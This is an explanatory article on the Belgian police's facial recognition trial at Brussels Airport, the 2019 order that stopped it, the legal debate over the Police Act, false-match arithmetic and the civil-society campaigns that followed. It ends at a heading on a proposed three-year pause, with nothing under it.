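# The police facial recognition trial at Brussels Airport and its suspension

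## What the police installed at Brussels Airport and how it was stopped

In 2019 the body that supervises police data in Belgium ordered the federal police to stop using facial recognition cameras at Brussels Airport, saying that no law allowed them. The police had tried the cameras in early 2017 and stopped comparing faces that March because of false matches. But inspectors who visited in August 2019 found part of the system still running.

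The federal police is Belgium's national police force. Its airport branch, the aviation police (LPA), does the ordinary work of a local police force at airports. It also controls the border, removes foreigners who are staying in the country illegally and records aircraft accidents, as a speaker told the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of parliament. Brussels Airport is in Zaventem, just outside the capital. Its operator, Brussels Airport Company, bought the facial recognition software and made it available to the police.

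The Supervisory Body for Police Information (COC) is independent of the police and attached to the federal parliament. Belgium's general privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority, does not oversee the police. Parliament made the COC a full supervisory authority through a law of 30 July 2018, according to the COC's *Rapport de visite* (2021), a report on a local force's drones issued under its French name, Organe de contrôle de l'information policière. The change came between the 2017 test and the 2019 inspection.

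### Live recognition and the passport gates

The dispute was about live facial recognition, which compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of wanted people in real time. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, classes this as a non-cooperative search, meaning that the person on camera need not agree or even notice.

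Brussels Airport already had automated passport gates that checked faces, and these were not in dispute in 2019. At a gate, the traveller presents a passport, a camera takes a picture, and the software compares it with the passport photo. This one-to-one check only tests whether the traveller matches the passport and does not search a crowd for suspects. VRT NWS's *Brussels Airport to introduce face recognition security checks* reported that the federal police presented the gates as a tool against passport fraud. Brussels Airport announced six of them for EU citizens arriving from outside the Schengen area, the zone in which European countries have dropped border checks between them. The police later called the gates unsatisfactory and decided to replace the €2.4 million system after only five years, according to The Brussels Times.

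### How the system worked

The project grew out of the bombings of 22 March 2016, in which the airport was one of the targets. The authorities then completely rethought airport security and included facial recognition in their plans, according to the Dutch-language article *Hoe gaan we om met gezichtsherkenning* (2019). In early 2017, the aviation police were running the software on four cameras.

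The software worked in two steps, according to Ragazzi and colleagues, who relied on what the supervisory body made public. It first took a snapshot of every face in the video from the four cameras, creating an individual record of each. It then compared the snapshots with watchlists the police had drawn up themselves (the supervisory body's report calls them blacklists) and counted a sufficiently close resemblance as a match.

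Because the comparison comes after the snapshot, the software has to make a snapshot of everybody, including the great majority who are on no list. The snapshot step can also run alone, so switching off the comparison ends the alerts, but the cameras still produce a record of each passing face.

The operator also has to choose what counts as "sufficiently close". Software of this kind generally turns each face into a series of numbers, computes how similar two series are, and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. A lower threshold helps the police catch more of the people they want but also leads them to stop more innocent travellers, and a higher one does the reverse. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

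### The 2017 test

The software arrived in early 2017 and the police disconnected the matching in March, so the test can have lasted three months at most. The system produced many false matches, alerts that wrongly linked a passer-by to somebody on a watchlist. Ragazzi and colleagues list skin colour, glasses, moustaches and beards among the features that led to these errors. Most of these are features that many people share or that a person can put on or shave off, which suggests the software was poor at telling apart people who looked roughly alike.

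The public record has no error rate and no count of the people scanned, so "a high number" could mean a dozen alerts a day or several hundred. Skin colour is the most troubling item on the list, but without figures for different groups of travellers, nobody can tell whether the system made more errors on people with darker skin, or how many more. Ragazzi and colleagues also found no public information on who supplied the system.

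### From the interview to the order

The project came to public attention two years later, on 9 July 2019, when the Flemish weekly *Knack* published an interview with Marc De Mesmaeker, the commissioner general of the federal police. De Mesmaeker had just returned from Brazil and Colombia and spoke enthusiastically about São Paulo's airport, where customs officers used cameras to pick out people with a record instead of having a hundred officers pull travellers from the queues at random. "We shall soon introduce that technology at Zaventem airport," he said, as translated in The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport to be equipped with facial recognition cameras*. He added that the police had an agreement with the airport's operator and the unions, but that the cameras would not go up everywhere because the subject was still sensitive in Belgium.

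The matching of faces took place in 2017, and the 2019 announcement concerned a planned deployment. In the interview, De Mesmaeker spoke of something the police would do. In a later text of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, members recalled hearing in July 2019 that the police were going to start using the cameras. Ragazzi and colleagues take the interview to mean that the technology was already in use, which De Mesmaeker's words do not support. They also misdate the interview to 10 July, probably because the supervisory body came across it that day.

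The supervisory body had not known about either. It wrote to De Mesmaeker on Wednesday 10 July, the day it learned of the plan, and asked for full details of the technology. The same day, the jurist Matthias Dobbelaere-Welvaert told Belgian media that the plan had no legal basis, The Brussels Times reported in *'No legal basis' for facial recognition cameras at Brussels Airport*. By Thursday the press was reporting a formal inquiry. The police replied that they needed no new legislation and aimed to work without a database, according to The Brussels Times.

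On 18 July the police sent the supervisory body a summary of the system's main components. On 9 August inspectors visited the federal police at the airport and found that the system installed in 2017 had never been fully switched off. The software was still extracting snapshots of people's faces from the video about 29 months after the police had disconnected the matching.

Accounts differ on which parts of the system were still running. Ragazzi and colleagues write that the matching step "had not been de-activated" and, in the same sentence, that the snapshot function was still in place. They also write that the police had partly disconnected the system, which makes sense only if the "not" is a mistake. According to the supervisory body's clearer interim report (DIO19004), the system was collecting and storing biometric data on visitors to the airport without comparing their faces with the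 watchlists. This account is more reliable because it comes from the people who carried out the inspection.

The accounts also differ on how long the snapshots lasted. The supervisory body wrote that they were stored, while Ragazzi and colleagues wrote that they lasted a fraction of a second. Both can be true, because software that writes a record and deletes it a moment later has still stored it. Neither account describes an archive, although a reader told that the police "stored travellers' faces for two years" would imagine one.

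Later in 2019, the supervisory body concluded in an interim report that the use of the cameras had no legal basis. It imposed a corrective measure, a binding order that the police stop this kind of processing as soon as they learned of the decision. The order ended the leftover snapshots and blocked the deployment that De Mesmaeker had announced. Two years later, Ragazzi and colleagues still relied on the interim report for the ruling, and they mention no final report in their account of the case.

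### What a small error rate does in a large airport

Since the real error rate never came out, an illustration with an assumed rate has to stand in for it. Brussels Airport had 26,360,003 passengers in 2019, or about 72,200 a day. Suppose that each of them passes a camera once, and that the software wrongly links one passer-by in a thousand (0.1%) to somebody on the watchlist. The police then get

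72,200 × 0.001 ≈ 72 false alerts a day,

which is one every twenty minutes around the clock. Now suppose that ten wanted people also pass that day and that the software spots nine of them, which would be a good performance. The police have 81 alerts, and eight out of every nine point to the wrong person. The software is right about 99.9% of innocent travellers and an alert is still usually wrong, simply because there are so many more innocent travellers than suspects.

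The length of the watchlist matters as well, and this is where live recognition parts company with the passport gate. Say that photographs of two different people have a one-in-a-million chance of passing for the same person. A gate makes one comparison per traveller, so it runs that risk once. A camera with a watchlist of 1,000 photos runs it 1,000 times for each face, and if the comparisons are independent the chance of at least one false match is

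1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.1%.

The same software, with the same accuracy, is then a thousand times more likely to produce a false match for each person it sees.

These figures do not estimate what happened in 2017, because four cameras would have covered only part of the traffic and the true rate could have been well above or below 0.1%.

### What the technology does now

That test is a poor basis for judging today's systems. British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, ran a six-month trial of live facial recognition in London stations from February to July 2026. It wanted to find out how well the technology works in railway environments, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests. The false match was the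 only alert in 18 deployments, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026).

One false alert in 500,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%, five hundred times lower than the rate in the illustration. At that rate, Brussels Airport's traffic would produce about one false alert a week. A rate based on a single event is uncertain, and the true figure could easily be a few times higher. Still, the problem of false matches, which ended the 2017 test, looks much smaller.

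However, the trial found nobody, and it cost £320,786 in equipment hire and staffing, or nearly £18,000 per deployment. Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, contrasted the police with shopkeepers. A shopkeeper who installs the cameras is content if known thieves stay away, but "success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught", as Carter quotes him. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past, or perhaps people did and the software missed them. The number of alerts cannot show which explanation is right. British Transport Police had decided to continue before the press reported these results. It extended the trial to November in a statement of 10 August 2026, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

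Other police forces have found people with live facial recognition. In Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), the entries for seven deployments between 21 November and 29 December 2025 add up to 47 alerts from about 135,000 faces, and the force classed none of them as false. On 19 December, it compared 21,818 faces with a watchlist of 9,290 photos in just over five hours, which is about 203 million possible pairings. There were 14 alerts, all of which the force counted as correct.

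Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months in 2026 and reported 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. They also said their system pixelated the faces of people not on the list in real time and deleted the images at once. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. The police divided the false alerts by all the faces scanned, most of which belonged to people the software had no reason to flag. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. In the British rail trial, false alerts made up 0.0002% of the faces scanned and 100% of the alerts.

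## Whether Belgian law allowed the trial

The supervisory body stopped the airport cameras because it could find no law that allowed them. It would have raised the same objection if the system had made no false matches. The police disputed that objection, and their argument was better than the outcome suggests.

Both sides argued about the Police Act of 5 August 1992, which sets out what the police may do. Parliament added rules on police cameras to it in March 2018. *La reconnaissance faciale dans l'espace public* (Teterina, 2023), a law thesis at UCLouvain, says that a general camera law of 2007 covered the police until then. The disputed provisions therefore did not exist when the police tested the matching in early 2017. The 2019 argument fits the original test less well than it fits the snapshots still being taken that summer and the deployment the police had just announced.

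### The police case

De Mesmaeker set out his legal position in a letter to the supervisory body on 18 July 2019, which Ragazzi and colleagues quote. He relied on article 25/3 of the Police Act, which lets the police use fixed cameras, including smart ones, in certain public places, including airports. Article 25/2 defines a smart camera as one with software that can process the images it collects, "whether or not coupled with registers or files". A watchlist is such a file. The government's explanatory memorandum to parliament on the 2018 bill gave two examples of smart cameras, those that read number plates and those that recognise faces.

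Two more provisions help the police's case. Article 25/3 forbids them to use visible cameras to collect information on people's ethnic origin, religion, political views, health or sex life, but Ragazzi and colleagues point out that the list does not include biometric data. The camera law for everyone else, which parliament amended at the same time, allows smart cameras linked to files of personal data only for reading number plates. Parliament evidently could have put a similar limit in article 25/3, but did not.

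The Act provides for "technical databases", which store data gathered by smart cameras, and De Mesmaeker conceded that the police could not create one for faces. But he argued that comparing faces in real time needed no such database and was "therefore, in our opinion, in accordance with the law". A police spokeswoman, Sarah Frederickx, had already told the press that officers would compare pictures of known offenders on the spot and in real time, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Inquiry into investigation project for Zaventem's facial recognition cameras*.

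The police were not alone in reading the Act this way. Frank Schuermans, a member of the supervisory body, said in July 2019 that the plan was possible if the police worked without a database, though it remained a delicate matter. He said this before the inspection, when he had little more than the announcement to go on.

### The supervisory body's answer

The supervisory body first questioned whether the Police Act applied at all. The Act's rules on data cover police work such as finding and prosecuting offenders, and someone testing software may not be looking for anyone. The supervisory body wrote that one cannot say from the outset whether the processing in a test already belongs to that work. The answer affected, among other things, the legal basis, who in the police was entitled to decide on facial recognition, how long the data could stay on a storage medium and how secure the system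 had to be. The supervisory body was "not entirely convinced" that the Act applied, but did not settle the question.

The supervisory body then found that even if the Act did apply, the police still had no legal basis. The Act described what a smart camera was but did not specify when and under what conditions the police could use one to recognise faces, on what medium they could record the images, or which data they had to keep. The detailed rules all concerned number plates. Articles 44/2 and 44/11/3sexies to 44/11/3decies provide for local and national technical databases of number plates, and nothing equivalent exists for faces. The supervisory body concluded that parliament had wanted to regulate only a database for number plates.

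Some later accounts report the supervisory body's opening doubt as a ruling. Ragazzi and colleagues write that the body "concluded that the LFP did not apply" (LFP is the Act's French abbreviation), but then quote the passage in which it was merely not entirely convinced. If it had ruled that the Act did not apply, article 25/3 would have been irrelevant and the police would have lost without the question of databases being considered. Teterina is closer to the text, writing that the supervisory body thought it far from obvious that the Act covered a test.

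Avoiding the Police Act would not have helped the police, because the general data protection rules forbid using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies. Teterina reports that the Data Protection Authority sees no basis in Belgian law for processing biometric data without explicit consent, except for identity cards and passports. Nobody had asked the passengers at Zaventem for their consent.

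### Whether naming a technology authorises it

The police relied on both the definition of smart cameras and Article 25/3, which gives them a power to use such cameras. If the definition includes cameras that recognise faces, the power would ordinarily include them too. Objecting that a definition does not grant permission is therefore not enough to answer the police's argument.

The question is better answered by asking how detailed a law must be when it interferes with people's privacy. Article 22 of the Belgian constitution guarantees respect for private life "except in the cases and conditions determined by the law". Article 25/3 covers one such case, fixed cameras at airports, but sets few conditions that matter for facial recognition. It does not specify whose photos may go on the watchlist, how serious the offence must be, who approves the list, or how close a resemblance justifies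 stopping a traveller. At Zaventem the police drew up the watchlists themselves, and no provision on smart cameras required them to leave anyone off.

In a February 2022 report on police use of the face-search company Clearview AI, the supervisory body (in French, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière) wrote that European case law requires a specific and clear legal basis when the police process biometric data. The law has to define the circumstances and conditions in which they may use the technology, and provide suitable safeguards. The report cited the airport as an earlier case in which such a basis was missing.

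The comparison with number plates also weakens the police's case. De Mesmaeker had defended the face cameras by pointing to number-plate cameras, which he said had helped to solve investigations and which citizens had learned to live with. Koen Geens, the justice minister at the time, saw facial recognition as a bigger step, according to a statement that Teterina takes from the supervisory body's ruling. He said that number-plate data help the police to look for particular vehicles in precise areas and, with some luck, the people inside them, while facial recognition could trace people through tens of thousands of cameras at once. He thought it obvious that facial recognition needed stronger controls. Parliament wrote a whole series of articles for number plates, so it is hard to believe that it meant to cover facial recognition with only an example in a memorandum.

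The police can point to two safeguards in general law. The Police Act caps the storage of camera data at 12 months, and the data protection law of 30 July 2018 requires an officer to assess an alert before the police act on it. But neither rule limits who can be put on a watchlist or how many people the police may scan to find them.

### Whether a fraction of a second makes a database

De Mesmaeker had conceded that the police could not build a technical database of faces, so the trial's legality depended largely on whether the watchlist or the snapshots counted as one.

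Teterina doubts that a real-time system could work without a database of face images, which she considers illegal. The watchlist may be legal, though, because the police draw it up in advance instead of gathering it with smart cameras, and the Act's definition expressly allows for cameras linked to files. The snapshots are harder for the police to justify, because a smart camera does gather those. The software at Zaventem kept each one for a fraction of a second, but Ragazzi and colleagues write that in law this was still a biometric database, and therefore forbidden.

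The police view is the common-sense one. Every digital camera briefly holds images in its memory. People usually call something a database when they can search it later, and no officer could have done that with snapshots that lasted less than a second. The result also looks odd because the police may keep ordinary video of a traveller's face for up to a year but may not keep a snapshot of it for half a second.

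Treating facial recognition differently from ordinary video is justified because the software makes and saves a numerical code for each face, called a template. According to the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière, this step already counts as processing biometric data, before any comparison takes place. So even if the police were right about the word "database", they would still need a legal basis for processing the biometric data of everyone who walked past, whether they kept the data for a year or an instant.

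*La Reconnaissance Faciale dans l'espace public* (Lequesne Roth, Kimri and Legros, 2020), a survey of European law and practice from the Université Côte d'Azur in Nice, gives a different reading and calls the Belgian legislation ambiguous. On its interpretation, the Police Act permits one-to-one checks, like those at the passport gates, because these need no database. The Act does not permit the police to identify people in a crowd, because that always requires a database linked to the camera, even if only a temporary one. The survey relied on press reports for the supervisory body's position, so this is an independent reading of the Act.

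The distinction between passport gates and live facial recognition is sensible, but the reason given for it is weak. A passport gate also has to hold a traveller's face in memory while it makes the comparison, so if a momentary store is a database, the gate has one too. A stronger reason is that a gate checks only the traveller who steps up to it, whereas live recognition scans everyone in view, most of whom are of no interest to the police.

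Lequesne Roth and colleagues also cite a report in the newspaper De Standaard that the federal police wanted to create a temporary database of travellers' face templates. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to work without a database, unless the police meant only that they would not keep the data for long. In that case, the two sides may have agreed on what the system would do and disagreed only on whether to call the temporary storage a database.

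### Whether a test needs the same legal basis

In its 2022 report, the supervisory body wrote that the Police Act and the data protection law apply even when the police process data purely for testing, and that pilot projects are not exempt. A police force therefore could not use the body's doubt about the Police Act to justify continuing a deployment by calling it a test. In 2021, when the use of Clearview AI became public, Schuermans had said more bluntly that there was no legal basis and that even a test was not acceptable.

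The later view that the Police Act plainly covers tests is slightly at odds with the 2019 ruling, in which the supervisory body was unsure whether the Act covered this one. The two positions are compatible if the body doubted only which rules governed a test, not whether any did. But its position did become firmer over time, and in 2019 the police could fairly have said that the rules for pilots were unclear.

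They also had a practical point, since nobody can find out how well a camera recognises faces in a busy airport without trying it in one, and a parliament deciding on a law would like to see some results first. However, a test on ordinary passengers processes their faces in the same way as an operation would, and a false match on a real watchlist still flags a real person.

The football club RWDM, in the Brussels district of Molenbeek, avoided this problem in 2019 by using only volunteers in a one-year trial of facial recognition at a fast lane into its stadium. About 500 people, a quarter of the season-ticket holders, agreed to take part and supplied a photo, according to Lequesne Roth and colleagues. Even with volunteers, a police trial would probably have needed some authorisation in law, because consent is not among the grounds on which the 2018 law lets the police process biometric data.

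### Biometric data and strict necessity

Article 44/1 of the Police Act covers biometric data, although De Mesmaeker relied on article 25/3 in his letter. Parliament added the power to process such data in 2019. The police may use it to establish with certainty the identity of suspects, convicted offenders, missing people, escaped prisoners and certain other groups. They need consent for witnesses and victims, unless the person has made the data public or someone's vital interests are at stake. The police must also consult the supervisory body if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, particularly through new technology.

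Lequesne Roth and colleagues suggest that this article might serve as a legal basis for recognising wanted people. The supervisory body rejected the idea in 2022 because the article is too general. "Biometric data" covers fingerprints, irises and voices as well as faces, and the risks differ greatly between technologies. In addition, ordinary travellers belong to none of the groups in article 44/1. The article could perhaps cover the photos on a watchlist, but live recognition also requires the biometric data of everyone the software compares with them.

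EU Directive 2016/680 governs how the police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Its article 10 allows them to use biometric data to identify a person only where this is "strictly necessary", and only with appropriate safeguards. One of three grounds must also apply: a law authorises the processing, it protects somebody's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Belgium incorporated these rules into article 34 of the law of 30 July 2018.

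Vital interests might justify an urgent search for a kidnapped child, but they would hardly justify a permanent camera. A traveller does not make a face template public by walking through a departure hall. The only ground left is authorisation by law, where the gaps in the Police Act are again the problem.

Besides having a legal basis, the police have to show strict necessity, meaning that they could not achieve their aim by less intrusive means. De Mesmaeker mainly argued in public that the cameras would spare officers from making random checks. That would save time, but usefulness is a much lower standard than strict necessity. The police had a stronger argument in the bombings of March 2016, since a camera that spotted a known terrorist entering the terminal could save many lives. Even then, they would have had to show that the system could do this, and the only test had ended in a mass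 of false matches. The supervisory body decided the case on the missing legal basis, so it did not have to settle the question of necessity. Any future Belgian law on live facial recognition will still have to meet that standard.

### The missing impact assessment

The police had also skipped a data protection impact assessment, which was required however article 25/3 is interpreted. An authority must make this written assessment before it starts processing data in a way that carries a high risk for people. In July 2019 the supervisory body said it had received no such assessment for the airport, The Brussels Times reported.

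The obligation dates from 2018, so it applied to the new plan but not to the test of early 2017. According to Ragazzi and colleagues, De Mesmaeker justified the lack of consultation by arguing that the Act already allowed real-time recognition. But the duty to assess and consult exists for processing that the law may allow but that puts people's rights at risk, so the police would have had to give the supervisory body an assessment even if he had been right about article 25/3.

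In the Clearview AI case, the supervisory body listed questions that the police should have asked beforehand, including which data they would process, whether the law allowed it, where the data would be stored and for how long. If someone at the airport had tried to answer the last two questions in early 2019, they would have had to look at the equipment and might well have found that the software was still making snapshots. The disagreement over momentary storage would also have come up in letters before anyone announced the cameras in a magazine.

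### What the order required

The supervisory body can make recommendations and give warnings, and it treats a corrective measure as a last resort. In 2019 it imposed one, ordering an immediate end to this kind of processing at the airport. (The supervisory body files the ruling as DIO19005; the number DIO19004, which also circulates, comes from Teterina's thesis.) The supervisory body is not a court, and some of its decisions can be appealed to the court of appeal within thirty days. A judge might have read article 25/3 more generously, although the lack of any conditions for facial recognition would have made that difficult.

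The order did not permanently ban the technology. The objection was that parliament had not regulated facial recognition, so parliament could resolve it by passing a law. Ragazzi and colleagues warned in 2021 that the system could then easily return. The police still wanted it and, according to Lequesne Roth and colleagues, promised to respect human rights and to consult politicians, the supervisory body and the body that represents local police forces before trying again.

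The police also changed their view of the law. In July 2019 De Mesmaeker wrote that the existing Act was sufficient. On 19 May 2020 the police told the supervisory body that they had no plans to use facial recognition software, because it required a more solid legal basis.

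## What the Ligue des droits humains and other groups objected to

Most of the groups that now cite the airport trial began citing it after the supervisory body had stopped it. In July 2019 the only critic in the news was the jurist Matthias Dobbelaere-Welvaert. The Ligue des droits humains (LDH), the French-speaking Belgian human rights league, later helped lead a campaign against facial recognition in Brussels. No LDH statement about the airport from 2019 is known, though it may have made one that got little attention. Its known demands date from 2021 and later, so they are a poor guide to what it thought in 2019.

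### A jurist's objection in July 2019

Dobbelaere-Welvaert, a privacy specialist, told the news agency Belga that the law did not let the police use facial recognition cameras, and that parliament would have to amend it or pass a new one. In his view, companies could use the technology commercially, for example to check in passengers, but the police could not use it for security. Brussels Express' *Facial recognition cameras at Brussels Airport “have no legal basis”, says lawyer* dates his remarks to Tuesday 9 July, the day of De Mesmaeker's interview, but The Brussels Times dates them to the Wednesday.

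Dobbelaere-Welvaert also doubted that the plan was practical. The cameras need photos to compare faces with, and the only suitable collection he knew of was Belgium's population register, the National Register, which is not meant for identifying people on camera. This objection did not apply, because the police were looking for a limited number of people and had drawn up their own watchlists for the 2017 test. He could hardly have known that, since even the supervisory body had not heard of the test.

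His legal argument held up much better. In July 2019 the police told Belga only that the existing rules were sufficient, and nobody was available to explain why. The supervisory body reached the same conclusion as he did later that year, and by May 2020 the police agreed that they needed a more solid legal basis.

Dobbelaere-Welvaert accepted the smart cameras in the Flemish town of Kortrijk, which can pick out a red bag or blue shoes without identifying the person. A law on facial recognition would have met his main objection, but it would not satisfy the groups that objected later.

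### The campaigns that followed

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil society groups, began its campaign against biometric mass surveillance in November 2020, about a year after the order at Zaventem. Its *Protect My Face* lists EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, and the French group La Quadrature du Net among the coalition's leading members, and LDH as a campaign partner. Statewatch reported in *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that the campaign built on national successes in Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Serbia. Belgium was not among them, although its police had recently had to stop using a facial recognition system.

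On 17 February 2021 the coalition started a petition for an EU-wide ban, seeking a million signatures, according to Reuters' *EU civil rights groups want ban on biometric surveillance* (2021). Fifteen months later, Reclaim Your Face counted more than 70,000 supporters, about 7% of that target.

Technopolice, a French campaign against police surveillance technology, had spread to Belgium by October 2021. Ragazzi and colleagues write that it held public forums, mapped surveillance technology and organised events there.

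### How well the objections fit the airport

LDH backed a 2023 Brussels petition that included the sentence "No law governs the use of facial recognition technologies by public authorities", quoted in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition and AI get the evil eye from community groups*. The supervisory body's ruling supports this for the airport, in the sense that no law authorised the system. But the sentence gives the impression that no law applied to the police, when data protection law did and allowed the supervisory body to stop the cameras.

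The lack of a law is also not the groups' main objection, since parliament could pass one. La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) demands a ban rather than a better legal framework or better-designed software. Someone who shares that view needs reasons that would still hold if the law were clear and the software accurate.

The airport case best supports the objection about secrecy. EDRi's *Protect My Face* (2023) criticised "secretive, disproportionate and rights-violating uses" of facial recognition around Brussels, with almost no transparency or oversight. At Zaventem, the police's supervisor learned of the project from a magazine more than two years after the test. Travellers are unlikely to have known more, although no published account establishes whether there were signs near the four cameras. A law could address much of this by requiring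 notices, a public register of deployments and prior approval.

The groups also object that the police scan everyone to find a few people. The snapshots at Zaventem confirm this, and more accurate software would still scan everyone. Even on the day in December 2025 when Greater Manchester Police counted all 14 of its alerts as correct, it scanned about 1,560 people per alert.

The petition went further and claimed that the technology gives the authorities the power to identify the entire population in public. The system at Zaventem could recognise only people on its watchlist. To identify everyone, the police would have had to connect the cameras to something like the National Register. The campaigners' fear is reasonable as a prediction, because the same cameras would work with a longer list and nothing in the rules on smart cameras limited its length. But nobody has shown that the police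 planned such an expansion at the airport.

EDRi also argued that biometric mass surveillance does more harm to racialised people, queer people, homeless people and other minorities. Part of this objection concerns errors, and the false matches linked to skin colour in the 2017 test support it, though only weakly without figures for different groups. The other part concerns whom the police look for and where they put the cameras. Even perfect software would not fix this, since a watchlist with a disproportionate number of people from one group will lead the police to stop a disproportionate number of them. The public does not know who was on the Zaventem watchlists, so the case neither supports nor refutes this part of the objection.

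EDRi warns that facial recognition deters people from demonstrating, but this is a general argument, and an airport test provides little evidence about it. The warning has become more pressing in France. According to La Quadrature du Net, the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced in autumn 2026 that facial recognition would be used to identify people in a protest movement.

### Whether a trial makes the technology normal

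Campaigners worry that trials get people used to the technology before anyone has debated it. The petition listed the normalisation of mass surveillance among the technology's risks. At the start of its own European petition, Reclaim Your Face complained that powerful actors were introducing harmful technologies "outside of democratic oversight".

The lack of debate was clear at Zaventem. The police ran the test a year before parliament wrote rules for smart police cameras, and in 2019 they had the unions' agreement before the supervisory body had heard of the plan.

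It is harder to show that the trial made anyone more willing to accept facial recognition. De Mesmaeker reasoned in the way the campaigners fear when he compared the new cameras with those that read number plates. But the trial itself had the opposite effect, because its discovery led to an order against the police. Ragazzi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that other Belgian projects for recognising people at a distance would have to wait until that decision was reversed. They mention cameras that the telecom operator Citymesh had deployed in a shopping street. These were capable of facial recognition, but at the time they only estimated crowd size, and the police received the data.

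Cameras like these are why some critics want a debate before the equipment is installed. In *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces*, an opinion piece first published in De Standaard, Rosamunde Van Brakel points out that a national law would let the authorities install the infrastructure widely even if they could use it only under specific conditions. Van Brakel is an academic, not a campaigner, but the worry is similar. Once the cameras are up, extending their use takes a change of rules or software, which attracts much less attention than building a new system.

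### The police reply

The federal police could answer the charge of mass surveillance with their July 2019 promise to look only for known offenders and to work without a database. By this reasoning, ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, because the system would not search for them and would keep no data on them.

Dobbelaere-Welvaert's point about the missing photo collection did not answer this, because a list of wanted people would have been enough. The groups behind the 2023 petition wrote that facial recognition in the streets would make people "permanently identifiable and monitored". They were not replying to the 2019 police statement, but their argument answers it because it concerns a power the police would have over everyone, whether or not they kept the images.

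Deleting a snapshot within a second protects people because the police cannot search it later. But it does not help a traveller whom the software wrongly flags in that second. This protection also depends on the police running the system as they describe it, and after the discovery of the leftover snapshots, they could hardly expect the public to rely on their assurances alone.

### Protect My Face

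In March 2023, eight Brussels organisations launched Protect My Face, a campaign for an explicit ban on facial recognition in the Brussels region. LDH coordinated it. The other members were LDH's Dutch-speaking counterpart, the Liga voor Mensenrechten; Technopolice; the digital technology group Tactic; the anti-racist movement MRAX; the refugee organisation CIRÉ; the trans and intersex association Genres Pluriels; and a collective concerned with colonial memory and discrimination. Half of the eight work mainly against racism or for migrants or gender minorities, which helps explain why discrimination features so heavily in the campaign's arguments.

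The groups petitioned the Brussels Parliament, the regional legislature, to grant them a hearing and to ban the use of facial recognition in public places and to identify people. Biometric Update wrongly describes this as a petition to Belgium's parliament. The groups also produced a three-part podcast on the tests the police had carried out without a legal framework.

The airport was one of their main examples. EDRi, in support of the campaign, wrote that the federal police had subjected people to unlawful facial recognition at Zaventem "in 2017 and 2019". The leftover snapshots of 2019 were also unlawful, but EDRi's wording suggests that the police were still trying to recognise travellers that year.

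It is unclear whether the groups got their hearing or whether the parliament ever voted on a ban, because the accounts of the petition date from its launch.

The groups had petitioned the Brussels Parliament, which has limited power over the police. Bernard Clerfayt, a member of that parliament, told its home affairs committee on 31 March 2026 that the parliament had no direct authority over how the police work and are organised. It had therefore adopted a resolution on relations between police and citizens in 2020 instead of a binding ordinance, according to the Commission des Affaires intérieures' *Compte rendu intégral des interpellations et des questions* (2026). Clerfayt was not discussing facial recognition, but the same limit would apply. A regional ban would not have covered the airport either, because Zaventem lies outside the Brussels region. The petition could put pressure on politicians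 and local police forces, but only the federal parliament could change the Police Act.

### How much the groups achieved

Ragazzi and colleagues judged in 2021 that Belgian groups had mobilised less than those in neighbouring countries. They wrote that Brussels hosts a great deal of activism aimed at the EU, but that this had not yet led to an equal effort at the national level, and that LDH had been less active than its partner organisations in France and Germany. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament commissioned the study, and two of the group's members publicly supported Reclaim Your Face. The group would presumably have preferred to read about a thriving movement, which makes the finding a little more credible. The researchers did not count protests, members or lawsuits, so the finding is still an impression, and it predates Protect My Face.

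They attribute this to Belgian law already being very restrictive and the institutions working, which left less to fight. The airport case fits this explanation well, because the supervisory body itself ended the system at Zaventem within months of hearing about it. In France, a court had to rule on facial recognition at high schools in Nice and Marseille, and found it unlawful because the students could not consent freely.

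The supervisory body acted on its own initiative, after learning of the plan from the *Knack* interview. Dobbelaere-Welvaert spoke out at about the same time, but nothing suggests that it acted because of him. Reclaim Your Face did not exist then, nor when a proposal for a moratorium reached the federal parliament in June 2020. The later campaigns kept the case in public view and asked whether the police should have this technology even with a law, a question the supervisory body had left to parliament.

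### The drone flights of 2025

LDH took a more direct approach when the Brussels Capital-Ixelles police, a local force, tested surveillance drones in 2025. It challenged the authorisation for the flights before the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court. Citymesh, the company with the cameras in the shopping street, flew the drones 144 times between April and June, according to The Brussels Times' *Over a hundred illegal drone flights carried out by police in Brussels* (2025). The case did not concern facial recognition, but it also involved police testing surveillance technology on an uncertain legal basis.

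A lawsuit has an advantage over a petition here because a court can annul an authorisation, while a parliament can ignore a request. A lawsuit also requires the police to defend a particular decision. But to sue, LDH had to know about the trial in time, which would have been impossible at Zaventem in 2017.

In October 2025, the supervisory body again acted first. Before the Council of State had ruled, it told the police that it considered the project illegal because a private company might be handling police data. It sent its report to the Brussels public prosecutor and the ministers of the interior and justice. It is unknown whether LDH's challenge prompted or hastened this. The police replied that they had collected and processed no data during the flights, a defence similar to the 2019 promise to work without a database. They also pointed out that the three-month test was already over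 when the opinion arrived.

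## Whether to ban, pause or authorise police facial recognition after the trial

The 2019 order stopped the airport cameras but did not change the law, so it was up to parliament to decide what to do next. It could ban the technology outright, as LDH and its partners want, suspend it for a few years, or authorise it under conditions. Since February 2025, an EU law has limited what parliament may authorise.

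### The proposal for a three-year pause

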